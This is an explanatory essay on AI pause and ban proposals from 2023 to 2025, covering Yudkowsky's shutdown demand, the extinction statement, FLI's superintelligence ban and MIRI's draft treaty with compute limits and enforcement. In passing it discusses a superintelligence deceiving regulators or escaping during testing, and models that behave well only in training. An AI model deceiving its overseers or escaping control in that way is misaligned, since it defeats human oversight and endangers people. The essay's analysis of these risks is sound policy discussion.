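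Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI's *The Closing Window*) also worried about this in 2023. He pointed out that some moratoriums meant to be temporary had become permanent, and thought that an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, causing a disastrous overhang, or need increasingly draconian pressure to sustain it. Heninger's evidence that bans tend to last is reassuring about the risk of collapse, but not about the pressure needed to prevent it.

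### Why stop at GPT-4?

Aaronson did not find it absurd to treat AI with extreme caution. He wrote that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might make him support a pause. But he asked the signatories four questions. Would their reasons also have applied to the printing press, radio or the internet? Why should the pause last six months, rather than six weeks or six years? How would anyone know that it was safe to resume? Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier?

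His last questions were for people who mocked language models and then called them dangerous. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he asked, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer? If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, why not say so?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's position could answer all four questions, although he did not share it. Someone who held it could reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that six months is far from enough but better than nothing. They could add that it will be safe to go on when people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is extremely impressive. The requirement for a mathematical explanation is a clearer condition for resuming than Yudkowsky gave in his article, but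 it is so demanding that it might never be met.

These questions are a problem for the letter but hardly for the shutdown. Aaronson eventually heard one explanation for the six months. A colleague who doubted that AI would end the world had signed because researchers kept writing papers about ChatGPT's safety, and then OpenAI released GPT-4 and made them obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. Still, the colleague had a point, because if models change faster than anyone can study them, nobody will ever know much about the newest one.

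Alexis Hunt, one of Aaronson's commenters, answered him without mentioning extinction. Hunt would pause until regulators were prepared for foreseeable problems, such as copyright disputes and disruption at work. Hunt said the pause should last about 18 months, long enough for a government to write rules and short enough to force it to. If the deadline were too short, Hunt argued, the government would miss it and have to extend it, and could then keep extending it.

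In the September debate, Manheim also wanted a regulator, modelled on the American Food and Drug Administration, that would watch the most advanced models for signs of danger. Alexander described a version in which the pause lasts only until the regulator is in place. This condition for ending the pause is much easier to apply than proof that AI is safe, because anyone can check whether an agency exists. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious. By his account, the Food and Drug Administration makes approval so expensive that few new medicines reach patients, but most of those that do are safe and reasonably effective. That record is fairly attractive to someone who fears extinction. Such a regulator would not satisfy Yudkowsky, because a superintelligence might deceive it or escape during testing.

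Even a stupid model can become more dangerous as it improves, because people give a more reliable system more to do and check its work less, so its rarer mistakes can cause more damage. Marcus could consistently have said that GPT-4 was overrated and that companies were putting it to use too quickly. But this argument supports controlling how companies use models, as he had proposed a month earlier, and only indirectly supports stopping at GPT-4. Aaronson was right that many signatories had no specific reason to draw the line at GPT-4, which was simply the strongest model that anyone had released.

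### How sure Yudkowsky needs to be

Aaronson could not see how a training run for GPT-5 would lead to the sudden death of everyone on Earth. He could imagine such a story, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 helping to save the world, and he did not see why the first was a thousand or a million times more likely. A commenter called Pat replied that Yudkowsky's plan did not need such odds and thought it would make sense at 90/10 or even 50/50.

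Belrose had a more specific reason for optimism, which was that AI developers can read and change every number inside a model. Parents and animal trainers can't do this with the connections in a brain, so they can only reward or punish the behavior they see. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to all the model's numbers would most improve its answers, then makes that change. Belrose argued that this would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would be part of the computation that produces the answers but wouldn't help the model get better ratings.

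Commenters on her essay were not convinced. One pointed out that planning and gathering knowledge do help a model score well, and that a very capable planner might come to see power over humans as useful. The same commenter doubted that researchers could distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. Access to every number in a model is of limited use if nobody can interpret the numbers.

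Since nobody could settle the probability, it is worth asking how much depends on it. The flight comparison under Yudkowsky's article left out the cost of enforcing a halt, and he had accepted some risk of nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody shuts it down, and *e* the share of that risk that a shutdown would remove. Let *q* be the chance of nuclear war that the shutdown would add, and *w* how bad such a war would be compared with extinction, where 1 means equally bad. Then the shutdown is worth it if

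*e* × *p* > *q* × *w*

The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from Yudkowsky, who gave no percentage in TIME. If the shutdown adds a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people, then *q* is 0.1, *w* is 0.25, and the added risk of war causes 200 million deaths on average. The next table shows how many lives the shutdown would save on average, before subtracting those 200 million deaths.

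| Chance of extinction without a shutdown | Lives saved if it removes half the risk | Lives saved if it removes a tenth | Share it must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 billion | 720 million | 3% |
| 20% | 800 million | 160 million | 12.5% |
| 1% | 40 million | 8 million | Cannot break even |

If the chance that AI destroys the world is 90%, even a shutdown that mostly fails is worth the risk of war. At 1%, even a perfect shutdown isn't worth it, because it would save 80 million lives and lose 200 million. The middle row uses 20%, roughly the chance that Alexander gave, and there the answer depends on how well the shutdown works. Removing half the risk would save four times as many lives as the war would take, but removing a tenth would save too few to justify it.

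The low row depends heavily on the risk of war. If the United States, China and Russia all supported the shutdown, it might add only a 1% chance of war, or 20 million deaths on average. The shutdown would then be worth it if it halved a 1% risk of extinction. People who care about future generations would also accept more risk of war, because extinction would prevent those generations from being born, while humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. If extinction is ten times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, *w* falls to 0.025. In the original example, if the extinction risk were 1%, the shutdown would then break even by removing a quarter of that risk.

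Pat was right that Yudkowsky does not need to be nearly certain of extinction, but the shutdown does have to work, and the risks in the formula are linked. A coalition that keeps threatening a country like Russia without stopping it increases the risk of war and gains very little safety.

Belrose's objection is more damaging here than Aaronson's. If a halt mostly lets careless labs take the lead, or ends in a sudden jump, it makes extinction more likely. Then *e* is negative, and no value of *p* can justify the shutdown. The more dangerous AI is, the more harm a botched shutdown does, so even someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone still has to show that a shutdown would help.

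The formula also leaves out the benefits that people would lose by not having advanced AI. Alexander thought that without advanced AI, there was at least a 50% chance that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* disputes this and finds that none of the dangers he named has a probability near 50%. Alexander still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers, and he did not conclude that people should rush ahead.

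*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post, says that researchers who had sounded optimistic about alignment a few months earlier no longer did after a string of incidents, chiefly one known as the HuggingFace hack. Its author thought a pause or slowdown now seemed pretty likely, which few people had believed in 2023. This weakens both Belrose's claim that alignment was going well and the common objection that nobody would ever agree to stop. But the author, who had at first advocated a pause, became more wary of one after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs.

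## Later statements without a time limit: May 2023 and October 2025

Aaronson had asked why a pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years. That question doesn't arise for two later public statements, which specified no length of time. In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that did not call for a halt. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a ban on superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public accepts it.

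### One sentence about extinction

The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, is 22 words long. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) contrasted it with the March letter in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

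The organisers kept the statement short because they thought people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know about each other and the public would know about them. They did not propose a law, a compute threshold or a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for guardrails and global action in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but signatories did not have to agree with him about those.

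The May 2023 statement drew people who would never have signed the March letter. Pranksters had put Sam Altman and Bill Gates on FLI's list, but both men did sign the May statement. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the list included the heads of three leading AI companies. No leader from Meta had signed when the press release came out.

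Yudkowsky also signed, and his name is directly above Nate Soares's. Neither of his complaints about the March letter applies to the sentence, because it mentions extinction and contains no remedy that he could call too small. He was willing to sign it even though it is milder than his own view, ranking AI alongside nuclear war rather than above it and giving no probability. The two texts differ in too many ways to tell whether the word "extinction" or the absence of a six-month limit mattered more to him.

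Aaronson signed despite his doubts about the pause. Moshe Vardi also signed, though he had told the MIT students that doomsday was not upon us. A person can hold that view and still think governments should work on the risk, just as they prepare for pandemics that may be decades away.

The May 2023 statement drew broad agreement, but it committed nobody to anything. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and keep training larger models without contradicting it. Zvi, who signed it and thought it was a very good sentence, wrote in 2025 that many people had become much worse on AI risk since then. He thought it would be interesting to ask them to reaffirm the statement.

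### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute went much further in its *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It asks governments to keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

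FLI's website now dates its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), to March 2026. The release lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

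Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to Akhil. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the March letter received.

FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes everyone who was unsure or wanted milder regulation. The figure that supports the statement is the 64%, though it comes from a poll by the campaign's organisers.

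FLI dealt with Yudkowsky's complaint about time by replacing the fixed period with a condition for lifting the ban. The ban lasts until the safety work is finished, so nobody has to guess how long that will take, and companies cannot wait for the ban to run out.

Like Yudkowsky's shutdown, the ban would stay in place while people disagree about whether it is safe to continue. FLI had in effect kept the March letter's general rule requiring good grounds for confidence, dropped the six-month limit, and added a requirement for public consent.

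Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is partly comparable to the approval of new medicines, but a drug company can make a medicine and test it on volunteers before approval. The FLI statement would forbid development itself, so scientists would have to reach their consensus without a superintelligence to test. If Yudkowsky is right that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, the ban should prevent such tests, but their absence makes the condition much harder to meet than the one for medicines.

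FLI did not say who would decide whether either condition had been met. "Broad" consensus could mean 60% of scientists or 95%, and the result would depend on which scientists were asked. Public buy-in is easier to measure, with a poll or a vote, but some sympathetic readers did not want it to count. One LessWrong commenter, who had signed the 2023 sentence, would happily have signed the 2025 statement if it had included only the scientific condition. After decades in California, they distrusted direct democracy for critical decisions. A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

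Companies might also win the public's consent through advertising, without making anything safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, remembered hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" because people would otherwise be angry and stop it. The scientific condition guards against consent won this way, as long as the scientists do not mostly work for the companies.

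### Signing with a note attached

Nate Soares signed the 2025 statement, although he would have worded it differently. According to Zvi, Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences". FLI let signatories add a note of up to 600 characters beside their names. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a LessWrong post urging safety researchers to sign, reproduces Soares's note.

He called the race to superintelligence suicidal but disagreed with both conditions. He thought the public should not have a veto over progress, and that leaders might have to act boldly without its consent. He also thought scientific consensus was not enough, because experts in an immature science can agree and all be wrong. A consensus of alchemists in the year 1100, for example, would not have guaranteed a potion of immortality. He wanted a mature science of making superintelligence beneficial, which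 is a stricter condition.

Another signatory, Tsvi, hesitated because the statement sounded as if building superhuman AI would be fine once scientists and the public agreed. He signed because he "technically" agreed with it as worded. FLI asked that nobody lift the ban *before* both conditions hold, without requiring anybody to lift it afterwards, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign without contradiction. A casual reader, though, would probably understand the statement as Tsvi first did.

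The notes partly solve a problem with the March letter, which showed readers Vardi's name but not his objections. Readers still have to look for the notes, and most news reports give only the names.

### What the ban would leave alone

Yudkowsky wanted governments to close the large GPU clusters and cap every training run. FLI's ban covers only superintelligence, so companies could go on selling and improving their current models. Hardin's press release presents the campaign as support for "controllable AI tools" in health, energy and education.

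How much other AI development could continue depends on how close superintelligence is, so people could agree on the statement's wording and still disagree about whether anyone has to stop. Zvi reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He pointed out that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can calculate where the critical thresholds lie, so on his view the same ban might already forbid the next large training run.

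One signatory commented under Zvi's post that FLI should have included artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the ban, arguing that anyone with a human-level AI could make it superhuman just by running it faster or running many copies. Another commenter also wanted AGI included, but thought there was not yet enough agreement on that, and that the statement was meant to establish that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad. The first commenter's argument poses a serious problem for enforcement, because if the last step only takes more hardware, inspectors who wait until a project becomes a superintelligence project will arrive too late.

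Even the definition of superintelligence varies between the statement's preamble, which describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the press release, which uses "most," a threshold a company would probably reach sooner. Both definitions describe the finished system. Inspectors can measure the compute in a training run while it is happening, but they can't measure whether the result will be a superintelligence. To enforce the ban, a government would have to choose a measurable limit, and the signatories never agreed on one.

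FLI's statement did not cover inspectors, penalties or what to do about a country that refuses to take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have tried to address these points in a draft international agreement, in which they propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Signing FLI's statement did not commit anyone to that agreement.

### Dean Ball's dilemma

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had been the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, mainly criticized FLI's statement for its missing details and called it counterproductive and silly. He thought most proposals for governing superintelligence were premature, although in September 2025 he had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years.

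According to Zvi, Ball thought that any concrete version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that enough coordination to prevent this would mean a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

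Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a shared value before they have a plan, because once everyone knows that many others care, they can work out specific policies. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what those policies would look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball partly accepted Alexander's comparison with the abolition of slavery. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever".

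Ball objected to the condition that the ban should last until superintelligence is safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. This surprised Kokotajlo, who imagined that FLI had added the condition as a compromise to please people like Ball. Ball's objection is understandable, because a temporary ban, unlike a permanent one, presumably requires somebody to do the research that shows superintelligence is safe. If that research needs very advanced systems, a regulator must decide who may build systems that are forbidden to everyone else, which would make the regulator extremely powerful.

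Tegmark answered with the example of child labour, arguing that people rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that legislators settled the wording later. Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark's example is a good answer to the complaint that FLI left its terms undefined, but it does not address Ball's worry about global power. A child labour ban protects a country's own children even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a country that bans superintelligence is not safe if a neighbour builds one.

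Ball's dilemma is weak because it assumes that a worldwide ban needs an organisation with unchecked power. A commenter on Tegmark's post suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency inspects nuclear facilities in many countries without acting as a world government. It has no army, and governments decide what to do about its findings. However, this system did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons. The world has survived that failure, but it might not survive one superintelligence built in violation of a ban.

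### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after the launch, Tegmark argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that people worried about AI safety had increasingly split into two groups. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. He added that Camp A tends to support voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to support binding safety standards.

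Tegmark pointed out that both camps had signed the extinction sentence in 2023, and thought the new statement conveniently separated them. He had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. He also wrote that someone at a top company would have signed but feared for their career. He offered people in that position a conditional signature, which would count only if, say, ten colleagues signed too.

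The executives' refusal to sign is revealing because signing only meant asking for a rule that would also bind their competitors, not promising to stop alone. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* makes this point about Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all said that they would slow down if they could, or at least that they wished for more time. An executive might still sincerely want to slow down but object to the statement's terms, especially the public's veto.

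Several commenters disliked being told to pick a side. One, whose position fit neither camp, favored trying hard for global coordination, preparing for a world without it, and not asking a relatively responsible company to stop alone. Another, apparently an OpenAI employee, would not sign because they found the statement vague and thought a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. They encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign, and did not believe signing would harm anyone's career.

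A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that someone wants to race. Signing is also imperfect evidence that someone does not, since *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* invited people from both camps, including those who still hoped to build superintelligence safely. Tegmark's division is more useful for describing what companies do than for classifying people by the statements they signed.

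### Did the March letter do harm?

Zvi signed the 2025 statement. He placed it between the May 2023 statement and the March letter because it calls for more than making AI risk a global priority but does not call for a pause now. In the same post, he regretted having welcomed the March letter, partly because critics had used it as "a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI.

Krishnan's "Stop AI" label illustrates what Zvi meant, since the statement would not restrict most AI. Supporters blur the difference too. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger described it as a call for a pause on superintelligence. He had held off on earlier "pause AI" appeals because he hoped the labs would make more progress on alignment. But neither Krishnan nor Wenger cited the March letter as the reason for his wording, and Krishnan might well have used the same label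 without the letter.

Zvi's other charge, that the March letter weakened the extinction statement, is harder to assess. The letter did not stop Altman, Hassabis and Amodei from signing the statement two months later. If Tegmark and Axios were right that the letter made it respectable to voice deep fears about AI, it may have helped the Center for AI Safety collect signatures. But a public that had just heard a demand for a six-month moratorium could easily have taken the second appeal for a repeat of the first.

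## From the shutdown demand to a draft treaty, 2023 to 2025

The later statements attracted signatures partly because they left out inspectors, thresholds and penalties. Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI were working out those details over the same period. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky had demanded a worldwide halt in a few paragraphs and given no figure for the compute ceiling. By November 2025, four MIRI researchers had turned his demand into a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

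### A chip registry before a shutdown

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, submitted a *Written statement* (2023) to the same Senate forum as Stuart Russell. He repeated Yudkowsky's prediction in calmer terms, writing that if people build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He thought solving alignment might take generations.

The first steps he asked Congress to take were much more modest. He wanted a registry of advanced AI chips that would record each chip's location, owner, use and cluster size. He also wanted more money to stop chip smuggling, and research into how an inspector could tell whether a cluster was developing AI. These measures would not have stopped any training runs, but no government could enforce a shutdown without something like them. He also suggested letting the government's new AI Safety Institute halt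 a system if its developer's tests revealed a national security emergency.

Bourgon raised the worldwide halt last, as something for the president's administration to explore. An alliance of countries would keep all frontier AI hardware in a few large clusters under the same monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries outside the alliance would not get advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and Bourgon did not mention airstrikes.

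He also gave conditions for lifting the ban, which Yudkowsky had not done. He said nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people fully understood it and could safely proceed, and until developers could keep it away from malicious or careless people. The Future of Life Institute used the phrase "broad scientific consensus" in its superintelligence statement two years later.

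In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and slightly more hopeful about governments, because the public had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than they expected, and Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week. They still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than anything else. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research, and that persuading decision-makers at the labs was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

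If governments would not impose a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to halt a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Like the six-month pause, this was a smaller request than a shutdown, but MIRI did not soften its description of the danger. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down" and rejected advice to be more diplomatic, because it believed only the full warning would persuade politicians to pass strong enough laws. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter for much the same reason.

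The January announcement also raised the problem that regulators may not be able to tell when they have met an exit condition that depends on safety. To get around this, Soares proposed that researchers could enhance human intelligence or copy human brains into computers, where success is easier to recognise than when building artificial general intelligence from scratch. He and Yudkowsky both thought that people should leave alignment to smarter successors rather than attempt it at their current level of intelligence. If they are right, thirty years of ordinary alignment research might not be enough to end the shutdown.

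### The book and its supplements

In *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger first published in February 2025, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments responded aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky had not given a number in TIME. One blogger, in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), strongly agreed with its advice to build an off switch first but somewhat disagreed with the long halt meant to follow. MIRI's governance researchers then compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and judged that all except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

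In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book suggested that owning eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring would clearly be safe. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* took this to mean that he saw no middle ground.

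*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a more detailed supplement on the book's website, argues that governments can find large data centres by their size, heat and, above all, electricity supply. A hidden site could generate its own power, but by the supplement's calculation, 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day. The writers admit that they are not experts in international law and call their ideas a first draft.

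The site also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version raises the limit on unmonitored chips to 16 and creates a new world agency. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. It would decide most matters by majority vote.

### What the draft agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) kept most of that text but put the United States and China in charge. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its place in any treaty that includes China is awkward. Scher and colleagues note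 that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

They also argue from a lower risk than Yudkowsky did. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so a government could accept their case even if it thought MIRI's 90% figure was absurd. They add that a government might also support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI by terrorists.

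The draft limits training by the number of operations in a run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban |
| More than 10²³, to modify a model made before the agreement | Ban |

The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵), so it would forbid some training that the 2023 letter would have allowed. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

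The chip rules would cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared sites and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but a site would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not tell what it was doing. Officials would track new chips from the factory.

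Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take about a week to do 10²² operations but two years to reach the ceiling. Someone with a small cluster could therefore train a modest model unsupervised, but not easily a banned one. Their timetable is inconsistent. The treaty text allows 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The appendix seems more realistic, since they admit clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

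The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must forbid, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden kind. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

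Governments would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to monitor. As a precedent, they cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. They note that the courts have never settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech.

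### One training run under the rules

Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s in one data centre and wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the ceiling. The draft's assumed speed for each chip is about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, more than double the round figure used above for Yudkowsky's large clusters, because it is based on a faster, less precise number format. At that speed the run would take only seven hours, but the company would first have to complete several steps.

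1. **Registration.** Because the site has more than 10,000 chips, inspectors would start monitoring it on the day the agreement took effect.
2. **Application.** The company's government would send the technical body the training code and an estimate of the compute, and let its staff examine all the training data under supervision.
3. **Approval.** American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both countries would have to give written approval, and either could refuse or demand changes.
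4. **Training.** Inspectors could use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to confirm that the chips were doing the declared work. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and could order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.
5. **Testing.** The technical body could test the finished model and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change.

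The company could not legally spend the same 5 × 10²³ operations on improving a model from before the agreement, because the limit for that is 10²³. It also could not train a new model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations unless the technical body had made an exception for that kind of work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

If the company got its approval, started training and did not stop at the agreed amount, it would pass the ceiling after 14 hours. Under the draft, anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the company's government would have to stop the run and report it.

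If the government refused, another member could complain. The accused government would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In those five days the site could do almost 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than eight times the ceiling, so the formal procedure is far too slow for a site this large. Inspectors would have to stop the run in the first few hours, or officials would have to do so with a remote switch built into the chips. The draft allows such switches but does not require them.

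If the Executive Council found that a country had violated the treaty, it could impose stricter monitoring, take away the country's chips or call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort is what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. In an emergency, a member could take Protective Actions without trying the other measures first.

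A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not take territory or overthrow the government, and it would have to stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

### What changed from the TIME article

| | *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
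|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | Shut them down | Keep them open for permitted uses, under inspection |
| Compute ceiling | Lower it over time; no figure | 10²⁴ operations, which officials can lower |
| Research into better methods | No limit | Monitor or forbid it if it advances general-purpose AI |
| Exceptions | None for governments or militaries; perhaps biology | None for governments or militaries, but lighter inspection of sensitive sites; other exceptions by permission |
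| Countries outside | Airstrikes if necessary | No AI chips; sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
| Exit condition | None beyond being "ready" | Suggested tests, none of them binding |

The biggest concession is to leave the clusters open, which would keep services like ChatGPT running but also leave countries able to break the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They kept the chips because they think inspections can work and because existing AI is useful.

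The limits on research make the draft stricter than the article, and they replace Yudkowsky's schedule of steady cuts to the ceiling. The ceiling can stay where it is if the limits stop people from finding more efficient methods. Otherwise, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the cut needs the Executive Council's approval.

The draft treaty keeps the threat of force but words it more cautiously. Yudkowsky had ranked extinction by AI above nuclear war, while a footnote in the draft calls a single superintelligence built outside the agreement "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". The draft also partly answers the legal objection to his proposed airstrikes, since a country that signs it accepts in advance that the others may attack its data centres. A country that never signs has not accepted this, so Scher and colleagues rely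 on the right of self-defence against it, and they admit that this may mean acting pre-emptively. Abecassis later described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, comparing it to alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

The draft comes closer than the article did to setting conditions for ending the shutdown. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for an alignment field with years of proven success, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single internationally monitored project to build AI cautiously. They present these as possibilities and leave the details open.

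None of the tests appears in the treaty's fifteen articles. The agreement lasts indefinitely, and the Executive Council can amend it whenever its members agree. The draft therefore specifies who decides, which neither the 2023 letter nor the TIME article did, but it gives no criteria for the decision. The United States and China could lift the ban after a year for commercial reasons, or one of them could keep it in place long after scientists thought it safe to resume.

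Other countries could not resume development by leaving the treaty, either. A member would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters before leaving, and the remaining members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues are more flexible than Yudkowsky about how long the halt should last. They expect to need decades, but they accept that a pause of, say, five years might greatly reduce the risk, and they want world leaders to weigh the costs and benefits of different lengths. Leaders can decide later to end a long agreement early if a short halt proves to be enough, but a treaty with a fixed end date would be much harder to extend if alignment turned out to be difficult.

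### Could governments enforce it?

Hidden chips are the most obvious difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days. It would need about eight months to do as much computation as outsiders estimate went into training GPT-4, and nearly seven years to do ten times as much. With the methods of 2025, a few such sites would probably not be a disaster. They would be more dangerous if one country linked many of them together or if training took much less computation.

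Scher and colleagues would use sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find what satellites miss. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member countries. A secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might report it out of fear of superintelligence. This is a reasonable hope in open societies, but fewer people would take the risk in a country that punishes informants' families, even though the draft also promises asylum to relatives.

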